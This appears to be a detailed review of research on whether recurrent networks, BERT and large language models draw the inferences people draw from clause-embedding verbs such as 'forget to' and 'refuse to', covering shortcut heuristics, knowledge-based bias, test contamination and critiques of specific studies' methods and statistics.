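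Small models and fine-tuned ones still show the old pattern. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 MultiNLI pairs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on MultiNLI and 99.9% on the entailed half of HANS, but 39.2% on the non-entailed half. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 45.1% on the non-entailed half. A training method that also penalised the model for fitting the answers under a bad instruction ("use shallow lexical heuristics") raised these two scores to 47.5% and 50.3%. Llama and Qwen are far more capable with language than the BERT of 2019, so the results suggest that fine-tuning on MultiNLI can introduce the heuristics, although the paper gives no scores for the same models before fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3%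 on the whole of HANS for Google's Gemma 3 1B, prompted with a few examples.

Outside HANS, the evidence is more indirect. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on inference pairs involving metaphors tended to fall as the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. Accuracy also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so overlap may not be the whole cause.

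Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models by deleting words that a human reader would need. They measured the share of a model's margin over chance that survives:

R = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, for example, scored 89.3% on intact MultiNLI pairs and had R = 70 without the nouns, so it still got about 72% right. Among the models that answered directly, R ranged from 36 to 70 on MultiNLI and from 14 to 29 on ANLI, a dataset for which annotators deliberately wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, had a similar R on ANLI (38) and MultiNLI (43), but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

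To find out why, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided the MultiNLI items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. When the nouns were removed, the three models whose accuracy held up best on damaged input lost less accuracy on the easy items than on the hard ones. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which also removes "not" and "never", they lost more on the easy items. Apparently these models were relying on the same small words as the classifier. The other models showed this pattern on MultiNLI inconsistently or not at all.

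The shortcut of associating "not" with contradiction matters for clause-embedding verbs because "not" also switches a signature from its first sign to its second. A model that has learned this shortcut will appear to handle "manage to" but will fail on "forget to". Separate scores for each signature and polarity will reveal the failure, which overall accuracy would hide.

### Hypotheses the model already takes to be true

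Large language models can use a shortcut that was hardly available to the networks of 2018. They may label a hypothesis as entailed because it matches a fact they learned in training. McKenna and others drew attention to this bias in 2023. For example, "The teacher assumed that Canberra is the capital of Australia" leaves open whether Canberra is the capital, but a model that answers from memory will label that hypothesis "entailment". In the results, this looks the same as the veridicality bias that people show with neutral verbs, although it comes from the model's knowledge of geography and not from "assume".

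Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages to answer them from. On 1,519 yes/no questions, the models still kept 64% to 89% of their margin over chance. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than guessing the most common answer, so the wording did not give the answers away, and the models most likely answered from biomedical knowledge learned in training.

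Stronger models seem less swayed by whether a conclusion is believable when the task is plainly one of logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and scored each answer against both the conclusion's validity (whether it follows from the premises) and its believability. The answers matched validity 81.7% of the time and believability 56.2% of the time. Six models scored above 95% on validity. Two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, matched believability more often than validity, by 8.5 and 14.5 points. The good results may not carry over to sentences about, for example, what a teacher assumed, because these do not look like logic puzzles, as syllogisms do.

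One control is to vary the facts and hold the verb constant, for example by pairing the sentence about Canberra with "The teacher assumed that Sydney is the capital of Australia". If the model answers "entailment" to the first and "contradiction" to the second, its answers depend on geography rather than on the verb. This does not work well with "know", because "The teacher knew that Sydney is the capital" is odd in itself, so it is better to test that verb with sentences about invented people. Another control is to ask the model about each hypothesis with no premise, group the items by whether it calls them true, false or unknown, and compare the errors on the "o" cells across the three groups.

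The short bleached sentence that White and colleagues gave their models, "something happened", is true whatever the premise when used as an NLI hypothesis. A knowledgeable model therefore has a good reason to accept it even after "Someone denied that something happened". Using "That particular thing happened" or replacing the nouns with letters avoids this problem.

People also use background knowledge, as in the experiment about Sophia's tattoo. A model compared with human ratings should therefore show some effect of plausibility, and the tester has to collect ratings for both versions of an item to know how large that effect should be.

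### Test items in the training data

If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include the test items, because HANS, MegaVeridicality2 and the CommitmentBank have been online for years. Ross and Pavlick took their premises from MultiNLI, so a model fine-tuned on that dataset may have been trained on some of the same sentences, even if it was never trained on their ratings.

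Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried three ways of detecting this for general NLI datasets, and all three would run into trouble with clause-embedding verbs.

- They hid a word of a test item and asked a model to restore it. Qwen3.8-27B was right 43% to 70% of the time on tasks with sentence pairs, but largely because it could copy the word from the other sentence. With only words that occur once in the item, the figure fell to between 23% and 35%. When the hypothesis is the complement of the premise, almost every content word occurs twice.
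- They measured how probable a model finds the rarest words of an item, since text it has seen should surprise it less. The highest values came from ANLI items based on Wikipedia, which probably reflects familiarity with Wikipedia and not with ANLI.
- They searched a public training corpus for runs of 13 words from the items. They found premises from 72% of the items in ANLI's first round and 21% of the MultiNLI items, but hardly any of the longer hypotheses. "Someone managed to do something" has five words, and a search for it would prove nothing either way.

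Deleting words lowered accuracy about as much on items whose text was in the corpus as on the other items, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that exposure had helped. Their search would have missed reworded copies.

Testing on new items is the most convincing control. One study took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026, had two other language models write hypotheses, and kept the 368 pairs for which volunteers' labels matched the intended ones. Some of the hypotheses imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its known clues. Without nouns, the eight models kept 50% to 75% of their margin on the imitations and 37% to 57% on the others. The models could not have memorised either kind, so the shortcut also works on unfamiliar text. The set is small, and most items got a label from only one of the fourteen volunteers, none of whom was a native English speaker.

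A tester can easily make new items for clause-embedding verbs by keeping the verbs, frames and polarities of a public dataset and writing new subjects and complements. If people rate both sets alike, a clearly lower model score on the new sentences suggests that the model memorised the public items. This test cannot rule out that the model has read a published list of signatures, such as PARC's, but a model that applies such a list correctly to new sentences has the knowledge that the test is meant to measure.

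### Controls matched to claims

Suppose a research group fine-tunes a language model on half of a dataset of natural sentences with 60 clause-embedding verbs, and the model labels 80% of the other half correctly. The three labels are equally common. The group wants to claim that the model understands what these verbs entail. The table lists the narrower claims this involves, with a control and an invented outcome for each.

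| Claim | Control | Invented outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the premise | Classifier trained on hypotheses only | 41% |
| It uses the verb | Same model, trained and tested with the verb masked | 58% |
| It does more than recall each verb's usual label | Mean rating of training items with the same verb, frame and polarity, turned into a label | 78% |
| It can handle verbs missing from the fine-tuning data | Leave out every sentence with 12 of the verbs and test on those | 62%, against 57% with the verb masked |
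| The result does not depend on one lucky run | Ten retrainings | 79% to 81% on trained verbs, 49% to 70% on the 12 others |
| It does not simply accept any clause found in the premise | Clauses under verbs in HANS, both halves | 97% entailed, 35% not entailed |
| It answers from the sentence and not from general knowledge | True and false complements under neutral verbs | "entailment" for 44% of the true ones, 15% of the false ones |
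| It has not memorised the items | New sentences with the same verbs | 78% |

The model uses the premise and the verb, since it loses 39 points without the premise and 22 without the verb. It has probably not memorised the test sentences. But the lookup table comes within two points of the model, so the rest of the sentence can explain very little of its performance on the trained verbs. On the 12 other verbs, the model gains five points from seeing the verb, but the retrainings differ from one another by 21, so the group cannot yet say that the model knows those verbs at all. The HANS result suggests that the model tends to accept an embedded clause when uncertain, and under neutral verbs it accepts true complements far more readily than false ones.

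The group can claim only that, after training on rated sentences with a particular verb, the model usually labels new sentences with that verb as people do. To claim more, it would need a larger set of held-out verbs, with several frames for each, and a masked baseline for every retraining.

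## Testing recurrent networks on every English clause-embedding verb

In 2018, White and colleagues tested three recurrent networks on MegaVeridicality2, their dataset of 3,938 bleached sentences. The networks had learned to score events from news reports and web text, and had not trained on any of the test sentences. Researchers who study clause-embedding verbs today mostly prompt large language models instead. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), for example, covers ten such models. But the dataset is still in use, and later work has had to address the 2018 error analysis.

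The sentences are based on a list of 1,007 verbs, which Carslaw and colleagues point out is incomplete and leaves out adjectives and complex predicates. The paper's description, "every English clause-embedding verb", is therefore slightly overstated.

### The three networks

All three came from Rudinger and colleagues, and all are versions of the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell c, alongside its hidden state h, and uses "gates" to control what enters and leaves it. Let x be the list of numbers that stands for the current word, and let [h; x] mean the two lists joined end to end. At each word t, the network computes:

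- forget gate: f = σ(W₁[hₜ₋₁; xₜ] + b₁)
- input gate: i = σ(W₂[hₜ₋₁; xₜ] + b₂)
- output gate: o = σ(W₃[hₜ₋₁; xₜ] + b₃)
- candidate content: ĉ = g(W₄[hₜ₋₁; xₜ] + b₄)
- new cell: cₜ = i ∘ ĉ + f ∘ cₜ₋₁
- new hidden state: hₜ = o ∘ g(cₜ)

The network learns the W's and b's, ∘ multiplies two lists number by number, and σ maps each gate value to between 0 and 1. A forget gate near 1 keeps the cell's old content, and one near 0 erases it. The network can therefore, in principle, store "forgot" until it reaches the verb in the complement.

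The linear network (L-biLSTM) reads the sentence in both directions, so the state at an event word reflects the words on either side. The tree network (T-biLSTM) follows the sentence's grammatical tree. On the upward pass, each word receives the states of the words that depend on it. On the downward pass, it receives the state of the word it depends on. If a word has several dependants, the network adds up their hidden states and uses a separate forget gate for each dependant. In "Someone forgot to do something", "do" depends on "forgot", so the downward pass sends the state of "forgot" directly to "do".

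In "Someone didn't forget to do something", "n't" and "do" both depend on "forget", and neither is above the other in the tree, so with a single layer the state at "do" would contain nothing about the negation. White and colleagues used two layers. In the first, the upward pass brings "n't" to "forget", and in the second, the downward pass carries the combined information to "do".

The hybrid network (H-biLSTM) runs both and joins their states at the event word. Each network then turns the state h into a factuality score v with a two-layer regression:

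v = V₂ g(V₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here g replaces negative numbers with zero. The state has 600 numbers in the linear and tree networks and 1,200 in the hybrid.

### Training on four factuality datasets

The training data came from three datasets of news text (FactBank, UW and MEANTIME) and one of web text such as weblogs, emails and reviews (UDS-IH2). Together they contain about 52,000 rated events, of which about 39,000 were for training. The four datasets shared one set of LSTM weights, but each had its own regression, so the network could learn about language from all four while allowing for differences in how their events were rated. A trained network therefore gives four scores for any new sentence, one per dataset.

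Rudinger and colleagues had already measured how well networks trained this way predict the held-out part of each dataset. These are the Pearson correlations for the two-layer versions:

| Network | FactBank | UW | MEANTIME | UDS-IH2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.828 | 0.722 | 0.469 | 0.771 |
| Tree | 0.716 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.723 |
| Hybrid | 0.820 | 0.749 | 0.495 | 0.760 |

On ordinary text, the tree network was the weakest on all four.

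### Hiding the verb and combining the scores

White and colleagues ran each network on every sentence twice, once with the embedding verb visible and once with it masked. They masked the verbs only at test time and did not retrain the networks.

With three networks, two versions and four scores each, every sentence had 24 scores. To combine them into one prediction, White and colleagues used ridge regression, which finds a weight w for each score p so that the weighted sum comes close to the human value h. The weights minimise

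Σ(h − Σ wⱼpⱼ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

where the second term penalises large weights, so that the regression does not fit accidents of the data. The size of the penalty, λ, has to come from somewhere, and choosing it on the test sentences would inflate the result. White and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation:

1. Set aside a tenth of the sentences as a test set.
2. Split the other nine tenths into ten parts. For each of nine candidate values of λ, from 0.0001 to 100, fit the weights on nine parts and check them on the tenth, rotating through the parts.
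3. Take the best λ, predict the test set and compute the correlation with the human values.
4. Repeat with a different tenth until every sentence has been in a test set, and average the ten correlations.

The regression is trained on human ratings from MegaVeridicality2, so the test does not purely measure transfer. But its only inputs are the networks' scores, so it cannot memorise how people rated individual verbs.

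### What the combinations scored

When the networks could see the verbs, the tree network did best, followed by the linear network and then the hybrid, almost the reverse of their order on ordinary text. Only the tree network did significantly better with the verb than without it. White and colleagues concluded that the tree network represents the inferences in this dataset better, although it is worse on more general data.

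Adding each network's masked scores to its visible ones evened out the differences. All three then performed about equally well, and each did better than the tree network with visible verbs alone. Some algebra helps to explain why scores from a damaged sentence would be useful. A weighted sum of the two versions can be rewritten as

w₁·p(visible) + w₂·p(masked) = (w₁ + w₂)·p(masked) + w₁·[p(visible) − p(masked)]

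The difference in square brackets is the effect of the verb. With both versions, the regression can strengthen or weaken that effect separately from the effect of the frame. The linear and hybrid networks may therefore have learned something about the verbs but given it the wrong weight.

Combining all three networks improved the result again. Together, their masked scores, which contain no information about the verb, did significantly better than any single network's masked and visible scores combined, and about as well as the visible scores of all three. White and colleagues interpreted the gain from combining networks as a sign that the networks capture different aspects of the inferences.

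The masked scores may have a less interesting explanation. Once the verb is hidden, all sentences with the same frame and polarity are identical. "Someone knew that something happened" and "Someone faked that something happened" both become "Someone [unknown] that something happened". Nine frames and two polarities leave only 18 different sentences, so a masked combination can at best predict the average rating for each. One network supplies four masked scores and three networks supply twelve, which makes the averages easier to fit whether or not the networks have learned different things. The better evidence that verbs matter is that all 24 scores combined significantly outperformed both the visible scores alone and the masked scores alone.

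The chart of these results shows no exact figures, but Jiang and de Marneffe later gave the 2018 result as a correlation of 0.64, against 0.60 for BERT trained on the same four datasets. White and colleagues write that even the full combination scored more than 10 points below each single network on FactBank, UW and UDS. If the full combination scored 0.64, the published correlations support this claim for the hybrid network on all three datasets and for the linear network on FactBank and UDS, but not for the tree network, which scored only 0.609 on UW. White and colleagues may have used newly trained networks for the comparison. They also left out MEANTIME, where all three networks score below 0.5.

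### The largest errors

White and colleagues list the 20 sentences on which the full combination was furthest from the human value. Here are ten of them.

| Sentence | Human value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone faked that something happened | −3.15 | 0.86 | 4.01 |
| Someone was misinformed that something happened | −2.62 | 1.37 | 3.99 |
| Someone neglected to do something | −3.07 | −0.02 | 3.05 |
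| Someone forgot to have something | −3.18 | −0.17 | 3.01 |
| Someone pretended that something happened | −2.11 | 0.86 | 2.97 |
| Someone refused to do something | −3.12 | −0.20 | 2.92 |
| Someone didn't hesitate to have something | 1.84 | −0.96 | 2.80 |
| Someone didn't hesitate to do something | 1.86 | −0.92 | 2.78 |
| Someone lied that something happened | −1.99 | 0.78 | 2.77 |
| Someone feigned to have something | −3.07 | −0.31 | 2.76 |

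In 18 of the 20, the main clause is affirmative and people conclude that the event did not happen. In the other two, both with "hesitate", the main clause is negated and people conclude that the event did happen. So in all 20, the human inference has the opposite polarity to the main clause. White and colleagues call this a polarity mismatch and conclude that the networks cannot capture such inferences.

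However, they write that the main clause is negative when the true inference is not positive, which is true of none of the 20 sentences. Deleting "not" makes the statement correct, so this is probably a slip, though the published proceedings have the same wording. Their conclusion about mismatches does fit the list, and Jiang and de Marneffe correctly restate it as a failure on verbs such as "fake" and "misinform" in affirmative sentences.

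The predictions also seem to depend on the frame. All four that-clauses on the full list have clearly positive predictions, between 0.78 and 1.37, while the affirmative sentences with an infinitive lie between −0.31 and 0.57. The combination seems to have a default prediction for each frame (probably true after "that", uncertain after "to"), which the verb barely changes. The list exaggerates this pattern, since a sentence with "refuse" or "fake" could only appear on it if the verb had failed to move the prediction. The near-zero and positive predictions are also wrong in different ways. The score of −0.20 for "refused to do something" has the right sign but is far too close to zero, while 0.86 for "faked that something happened" suggests that the faked event was real.

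### Which frames the errors came from

Twenty sentences are about half a per cent of the dataset, so White and colleagues also ran a regression on the errors for all 3,938. The regression predicts the logarithm of the error's size from the human judgement, the matrix polarity, the frame and the interactions among them. It also allows verbs to differ in how hard they are overall and in how much their difficulty changes between affirmative and negated sentences.

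The three-way interaction was statistically reliable (χ² = 27.97, df = 8, p < 0.001), so the effect of a mismatch varies by frame, as the table shows. A positive number in the first column means that errors are larger than average for sentences rated in the middle of the scale. A negative number in the second column means that errors tend to be larger when the human value and the main clause have opposite signs. Each number in the second column is the sum of the general effect, 0.02, and the effect for that frame.

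| Frame | Size of error | Mismatch effect |
|---|---|---|
| active, that-clause | 0.09 | −0.15 |
| passive, that-clause | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| "for" and infinitive | −0.34 | 0.14 |
| object and infinitive, event | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| object and infinitive, state | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| passive and infinitive, event | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| passive and infinitive, state | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| plain infinitive, event | −0.07 | 0.08 |
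| plain infinitive, state | −0.04 | 0.04 |

The paper gives no coefficients for the passive that-clause ("Someone was told that something happened"), but they can be calculated from those of the other eight frames because the regression is coded so that the nine frame effects add up to zero. White and colleagues name the passive infinitive with a state ("Someone was refused to have something") as the worst frame, but their coefficients imply that the passive that-clause was worse. They seem to have compared only the eight frames with printed coefficients.

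The mismatch effect is not general either. Its average over the nine frames is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03, so it is indistinguishable from zero. White and colleagues trace the effect to active that-clauses and passive infinitives with a state, but passive that-clauses show it too. In sentences like "Someone wanted someone to have something", the errors were larger when the signs matched. Plain infinitives, which supply 12 of the 20 worst errors, show almost no mismatch effect. The logarithm probably explains some of this, since it treats an increase in error from 0.1 to 0.2 as equal to one from 1.5 to 3. The regression mostly describes the many small and medium errors rather than the few extreme ones in the list of worst errors.

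The regression explains little of the variation in the logged errors. Frame, polarity and human value together account for 5% of it, and adding the differences between verbs brings this to 20%. The remaining 80% is variation between sentences that the regression does not capture, including noise in the human ratings. The coefficients therefore cannot reliably predict how a network will do on a particular verb in a particular frame.

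### Looking for the verb in the hidden states

White and colleagues also asked why the tree network depended more on the verb than the other two networks did. They suspected that it mixes information about the verb more thoroughly with information about the grammar. To test this, they measured how easily the embedding verb can be recovered from the hidden state at the embedded verb, for example "forgot" from the state at "do".

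The method, canonical correlation analysis, takes two tables with one row per sentence. The first contains the numbers that represent the embedding verb, and the second contains the network's hidden state.

1. Choose a weight for every column in the first table and every column in the second, and add up each row, so that each sentence has one total from each table.
2. Adjust the weights until the two totals correlate as strongly as possible. This is the first canonical correlation.
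3. Look for another set of weights that gives the highest correlation, on condition that the new totals are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
4. Repeat.

High correlations mean that a weighted sum of the hidden state recovers a good deal about which verb the sentence contained. White and colleagues found that the first 50 correlations were substantially lower for the tree network than for the other two networks. They read this as support for their idea that the tree network makes the most use of the verb but stores it in a form that a weighted sum cannot easily separate from other information. They call this entanglement.

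They think the pattern probably arises at least partly because the two networks pass their numbers through different functions. The linear network uses tanh, a smooth curve between −1 and 1, while the tree network uses a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result may therefore have little to do with trees. Running both networks with the same function would have settled the question.

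Low correlations would also arise if the tree network had discarded much of the information about the verb. White and colleagues found that the tree network's score fell when they masked the verb, so some of that information must reach the event word, but the fall does not show how much. The analysis also lacks a comparison with random numbers. With hundreds of columns in each table and fewer than 4,000 sentences, searching for the best weights produces sizeable correlations even where there is no relationship, and the hybrid network's state has twice as many columns as the others.

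### What the training data could have taught

A network can fail this test because its design cannot represent the inference or because nothing in its training required it. The experiment cannot separate these causes because all three networks learned from the same four datasets, but there are good reasons to suspect the data.

Clause-embedding verbs with false complements were probably rare in training. In the part of UDS-IH2 that Rudinger and colleagues used for development, "forget to" governs a rated event only twice. Negation was also uncommon there, with 98 events that had their own "not" and no modal verb, compared with 2,244 that had neither. The linear network's average error was 1.40 on the negated events and 0.93 on those with neither, so it did worse with negation even in the simplest case.

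Adding verb signatures to the networks' inputs also helped little on ordinary text. Rudinger and colleagues gave some of their networks extra inputs that marked the signatures of 92 implicative and 95 factive verbs, along with a score for how often a verb and its complement agree in tense. With these inputs, the linear network's correlation fell from 0.826 to 0.796 on FactBank and from 0.768 to 0.755 on UDS-IH2, and rose only from 0.719 to 0.730 on UW.

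Some of the training labels conflict with the test. UDS-IH2's annotators judged whether an event had already happened or was happening now, and were told to mark future events as not having happened. In the training data, events under "hope to" have an average rating of −2.49 and events under "plan to" −2.42, both lower than the −1.18 for events under "forget to". But "hope to" has a neutral signature, meaning it doesn't imply whether the event happened. A network that learned these labels perfectly would be wrong about neutral verbs, and the ridge regression could not correct the errors for individual verbs.

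White and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. Their error bars cover only variation between test sets, so the ranking of the three networks might change if someone trained them again. They also do not report the score of a simple table of average ratings for the 18 combinations of frame and polarity, which would show how much of the 0.64 requires a network.

Training a network on the judgements themselves would test whether it can learn these inferences when its training data require them. *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) made this possible for NLI models by pairing each of the 3,938 sentences with three hypotheses: "That thing happened", "That thing may or may not have happened" and "That thing didn't happen". The hypothesis that matched the raters' majority answer counted as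 entailed and the other two as not entailed, so a model that always answers "not entailed" is right on two thirds of the 11,814 pairs. Poliak and colleagues split the sentences randomly into training and test portions, so a test verb can also occur in training with another frame or the opposite polarity.

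## Testing BERT on clause-embedding verbs

BERT and related models are pretrained on a large body of ordinary text, so they have processed "refuse to" and "pretend that" many times before training on labelled examples. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested whether this is enough for BERT to draw the same inferences as people. The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning data. BERT did poorly after training on general inference pairs or on rated events from news and web text, but well after training on rated sentences with the same verbs. The high scores may mean that BERT learned how a verb's inference changes with its frame, or that it memorised which verbs go with which ratings.

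### Fine-tuning on general inference data

Ross and Pavlick fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, leaving out the pairs they had used to build their own test, then tested it on their 2,996 pairs. BERT's label matched the human label on 34% of the affirmative pairs and 44% of the negated ones. Its scores had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.63 on the affirmative pairs and 0.57 on the negated ones, while a single rater reached 0.78 and 0.74 against the other two.

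The correlations are better than the accuracy because BERT ranked the sentences in roughly the right order, but its probabilities were far too extreme. People's ratings covered the whole scale, while on affirmative sentences BERT nearly always gave one label a probability above 99%. For neutral verbs such as "hope to", that label was usually "entailment". People also tend to treat such complements as true, so BERT exaggerated a human bias.

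| Signature | Example verbs | Accuracy, affirmative | Correlation, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Correlation, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ | realize that, know that | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| +/− | manage to, begin to | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| −/+ | forget to, fail to | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| o/+ | suspect that, explain that | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| o/− | attempt to | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
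| −/o | refuse to, decline to | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| +/o | show that, confirm that | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| o/o | try to, hope to | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

BERT did best where the signature has a minus, in both affirmative and negated sentences. It got "refused to" right 93% of the time, but on negated sentences with the same verbs it matched the human label on only about one pair in 55. People usually conclude from "The commission did not refuse to interpret it" that the commission interpreted it, but BERT did not.

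The overall accuracy mostly reflects the last row, which supplies 935 of the 1,498 sentences. Without it, accuracy is about 55% on affirmative pairs and 42% on negated ones. Correlations within a signature are also mostly lower than the overall correlations, especially for affirmative factives (0.17). BERT could tell "refuse to" from "know that", but it was much worse at telling a convincing use of "know that" from a doubtful one. Part of this drop in correlation is unavoidable, because ratings within one signature vary less than ratings across all of them.

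### Swapping the verb and the complementiser

A model could reach these scores by reacting to a verb anywhere in the sentence. To check, Ross and Pavlick edited their sentences and looked at how BERT's answers changed. With "attempt to" as the target, the edits look like this:

1. Insert the verb into a sentence with the right frame. "They tried to get his attention" becomes "They attempted to get his attention".
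2. Insert it into a sentence with the wrong frame. "I decided that the department had acted illegally" becomes "I attempted that the department had acted illegally".
3. Insert it into the complement, where it should have no effect. "He tried to overcome the sensation" becomes "He tried to attempt the sensation", and the hypothesis becomes "He attempted the sensation".
4. Keep the verb and swap the complementiser, the word that introduces the complement. "They attempted to get his attention" becomes "They attempted that get his attention".

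They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the share of each label after the edit and q is its share in a reference set. It is zero when the shares are identical. In an invented example, BERT labels 5% of the edited sentences as entailment, 10% as neutral and 85% as contradiction, and the reference shares are 40%, 35% and 25%. The divergence is about 0.81.

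The target reference set contains BERT's answers to the original sentences with the verb in question, and the baseline reference set contains its answers to the whole dataset. If BERT responds to the inserted verb, its answers should move close to the target and away from the baseline. Ross and Pavlick report results by signature, so the figures for "attempt to" cover that verb alone, while those for "forget to" and "fail to" are combined.

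| Edit | attempt to: distance from target | attempt to: distance from baseline | forget to, fail to: distance from target | forget to, fail to: distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb, affirmative | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| Main verb, negated | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.40 |
| Inside the complement, affirmative | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Inside the complement, negated | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.42 |
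| Main verb, right frame | 0.06 | – | 0.05 | – |
| Main verb, wrong frame | 0.86 | – | 1.72 | – |
| Swapped complementiser | 0.00 | – | 0.10 | – |

In negated sentences, inserting "attempt" as the main verb gave answers close to the target (0.07) and far from the baseline (0.76), so BERT responded to the verb. The affirmative sentences can't show whether it did, because BERT answers "entailment" to most of them, which makes the target and the baseline nearly the same.

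If BERT is sensitive to the verb's position, inserting the verb into the complement should leave its answers near the baseline, as it did for "forget" and "fail". For "attempt" in negated sentences, the answers were almost identical to the target (0.01), as if the verb's position did not matter. Verbs like "manage to" show the same pattern. BERT may answer "contradiction" to most negated sentences with an infinitive, whatever the verb, and this is also its usual answer to "did not attempt to". Ross and Pavlick call the evidence on position encouraging though not overwhelming, which seems fair.

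The frame clearly mattered, since BERT's answers for the same verb were near the target in the right frame and far from it in the wrong one. However, most of the wrong-frame sentences are ungrammatical, so the answers could have changed because of the bad grammar, even if BERT had not learned that "forget to" and "forget that" support different conclusions. Swapping the complementiser after "attempt" had no effect, so the verb alone seems to have determined the answer there. Ross and Pavlick argue that BERT must use more of the sentence than the verb and the word after it, since the swap generally changed its answers less than the wrong frame did. The swap did change them less for five of the eight signatures, but it changed them more for o/+, +/o and o/o, which cover most of the verbs.

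### What 85% F1 on the CommitmentBank hid

In 2019, Jiang and de Marneffe tested BERT on their recast version of the CommitmentBank, using 250 passages for training and 250 for testing. They report F1 as well as accuracy. F1 for one label is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct) and recall (the share of items with that label that the model labels correctly). Averaging F1 over the three labels gives the 16 neutral test items as much weight as the 121 contradictions.

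They compared BERT with five rules that need no training:

1. A passage with a modal is an entailment.
2. "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe" makes it a contradiction.
3. A factive verb makes it an entailment.
4. Any other negation makes it a contradiction.
5. Everything else is neutral.

| System | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 69.2 | 47.6 |
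| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 77.6 | 66.7 |
| Five rules | 81.2 | 71.3 |
| BERT, trained on the CommitmentBank | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI, then the CommitmentBank | 91.2 | 85.3 |
| People | 98.9 | 95.8 |

BERT trained only on MultiNLI did worse than the rules. The best version clearly beat them, but 80% of its predictions matched theirs. Jiang and de Marneffe found that BERT's F1 was 89.4% on the 203 test items the rules got right and 68.5% on the 47 they got wrong. In one passage that BERT got wrong, the narrator complains that people take him for Franz Kafka, and ends with "Maybe they really thought I was Franz Kafka". BERT answered that he was Kafka. The modal "maybe" points to entailment, as in the first rule, but the earlier text makes clear that the narrator is someone else.

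The training data also contained clues that have little to do with the verb. About 80% of the contradictions came from telephone conversations, so "uh", "I mean" and speaker markers were associated with that label. A model could use them to recognise the genre and guess the label from it.

Jiang and de Marneffe then tested whether BERT's representations encoded the features used in the rules. They froze the fine-tuned network and trained a small classifier to predict, from its representation of the passage, whether the verb was factive and which environment it appeared in. The classifier always predicted "not factive" and "negation". When they also let BERT's weights change, it learned both features. They concluded that BERT had relied on other statistical clues for its NLI answers. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because the classifier received only the single vector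 from which BERT computes its label. The vectors for individual words may have contained information about the verb. It would be surprising if BERT had encoded nothing about negation and still agreed with the rules so often.

### Transfer against in-domain training

Two years later, Jiang and de Marneffe turned to event factuality prediction. They used the same large version of BERT as in 2019 and added a small network that turns BERT's representation of the event phrase into a score from −3 to 3. For the transfer test, they trained the model on the same four datasets used to train the 2018 networks. For the in-domain tests, the training data included part of the dataset under test.

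| Test set | Older systems, transfer | BERT, transfer | BERT, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaVeridicality2, correlation | 0.64 (recurrent networks) | 0.60 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| MegaVeridicality2, mean absolute error | not reported | 1.09 | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| CommitmentBank, correlation | 0.33 (recurrent), 0.50 (hand-written rules) | 0.59 | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| CommitmentBank, mean absolute error | 1.87 (recurrent), 2.04 (hand-written rules) | 1.40 | 0.62 to 0.78 |

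Despite its size and pretraining, BERT did no better than the recurrent networks on the bleached sentences, and Jiang and de Marneffe conclude that it does not generalise to embedded events. But the comparison puts BERT at a disadvantage. The recurrent networks' 0.64 came from combining 24 scores, using weights from a regression that White and colleagues had fitted to MegaVeridicality2's own ratings, whereas BERT had a single score with no such fitting. The two studies also computed the human value for each sentence differently. The results suggest no clear gain in transfer for BERT, but they do not establish that it was worse.

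The gap between transfer and in-domain training is much larger than this mismatch could explain. The transfer correlation of 0.60 accounts for 36% of the variation in the ratings, and the in-domain correlation of 0.87 accounts for about 76%. But Jiang and de Marneffe deliberately gave the in-domain training and test sets a similar distribution of verbs, so BERT had usually seen a test verb in training with another frame or the opposite polarity. In-domain training also taught BERT how the raters used the scale and how bleached sentences look, and the experiment does not separate these gains from knowledge of the verbs.

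### Errors where the usual pattern breaks

If BERT mostly learned the typical rating for each verb, its errors should be largest on sentences whose rating is untypical. Jiang and de Marneffe tested this with their "expected inference", the mean rating of training items with the same verb and grammatical features. For two news datasets and FactBank, where many events are not embedded, they used the output of a rule-based system instead. They then fitted a regression across six datasets to predict the size of BERT's error from the distance d between the expected inference and the human rating:

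BERT's error ≈ a + b × d

The slope b was positive for all six.

| Dataset | Slope b |
|---|---|
| Ross and Pavlick's data | 0.468 |
| CommitmentBank | 0.265 |
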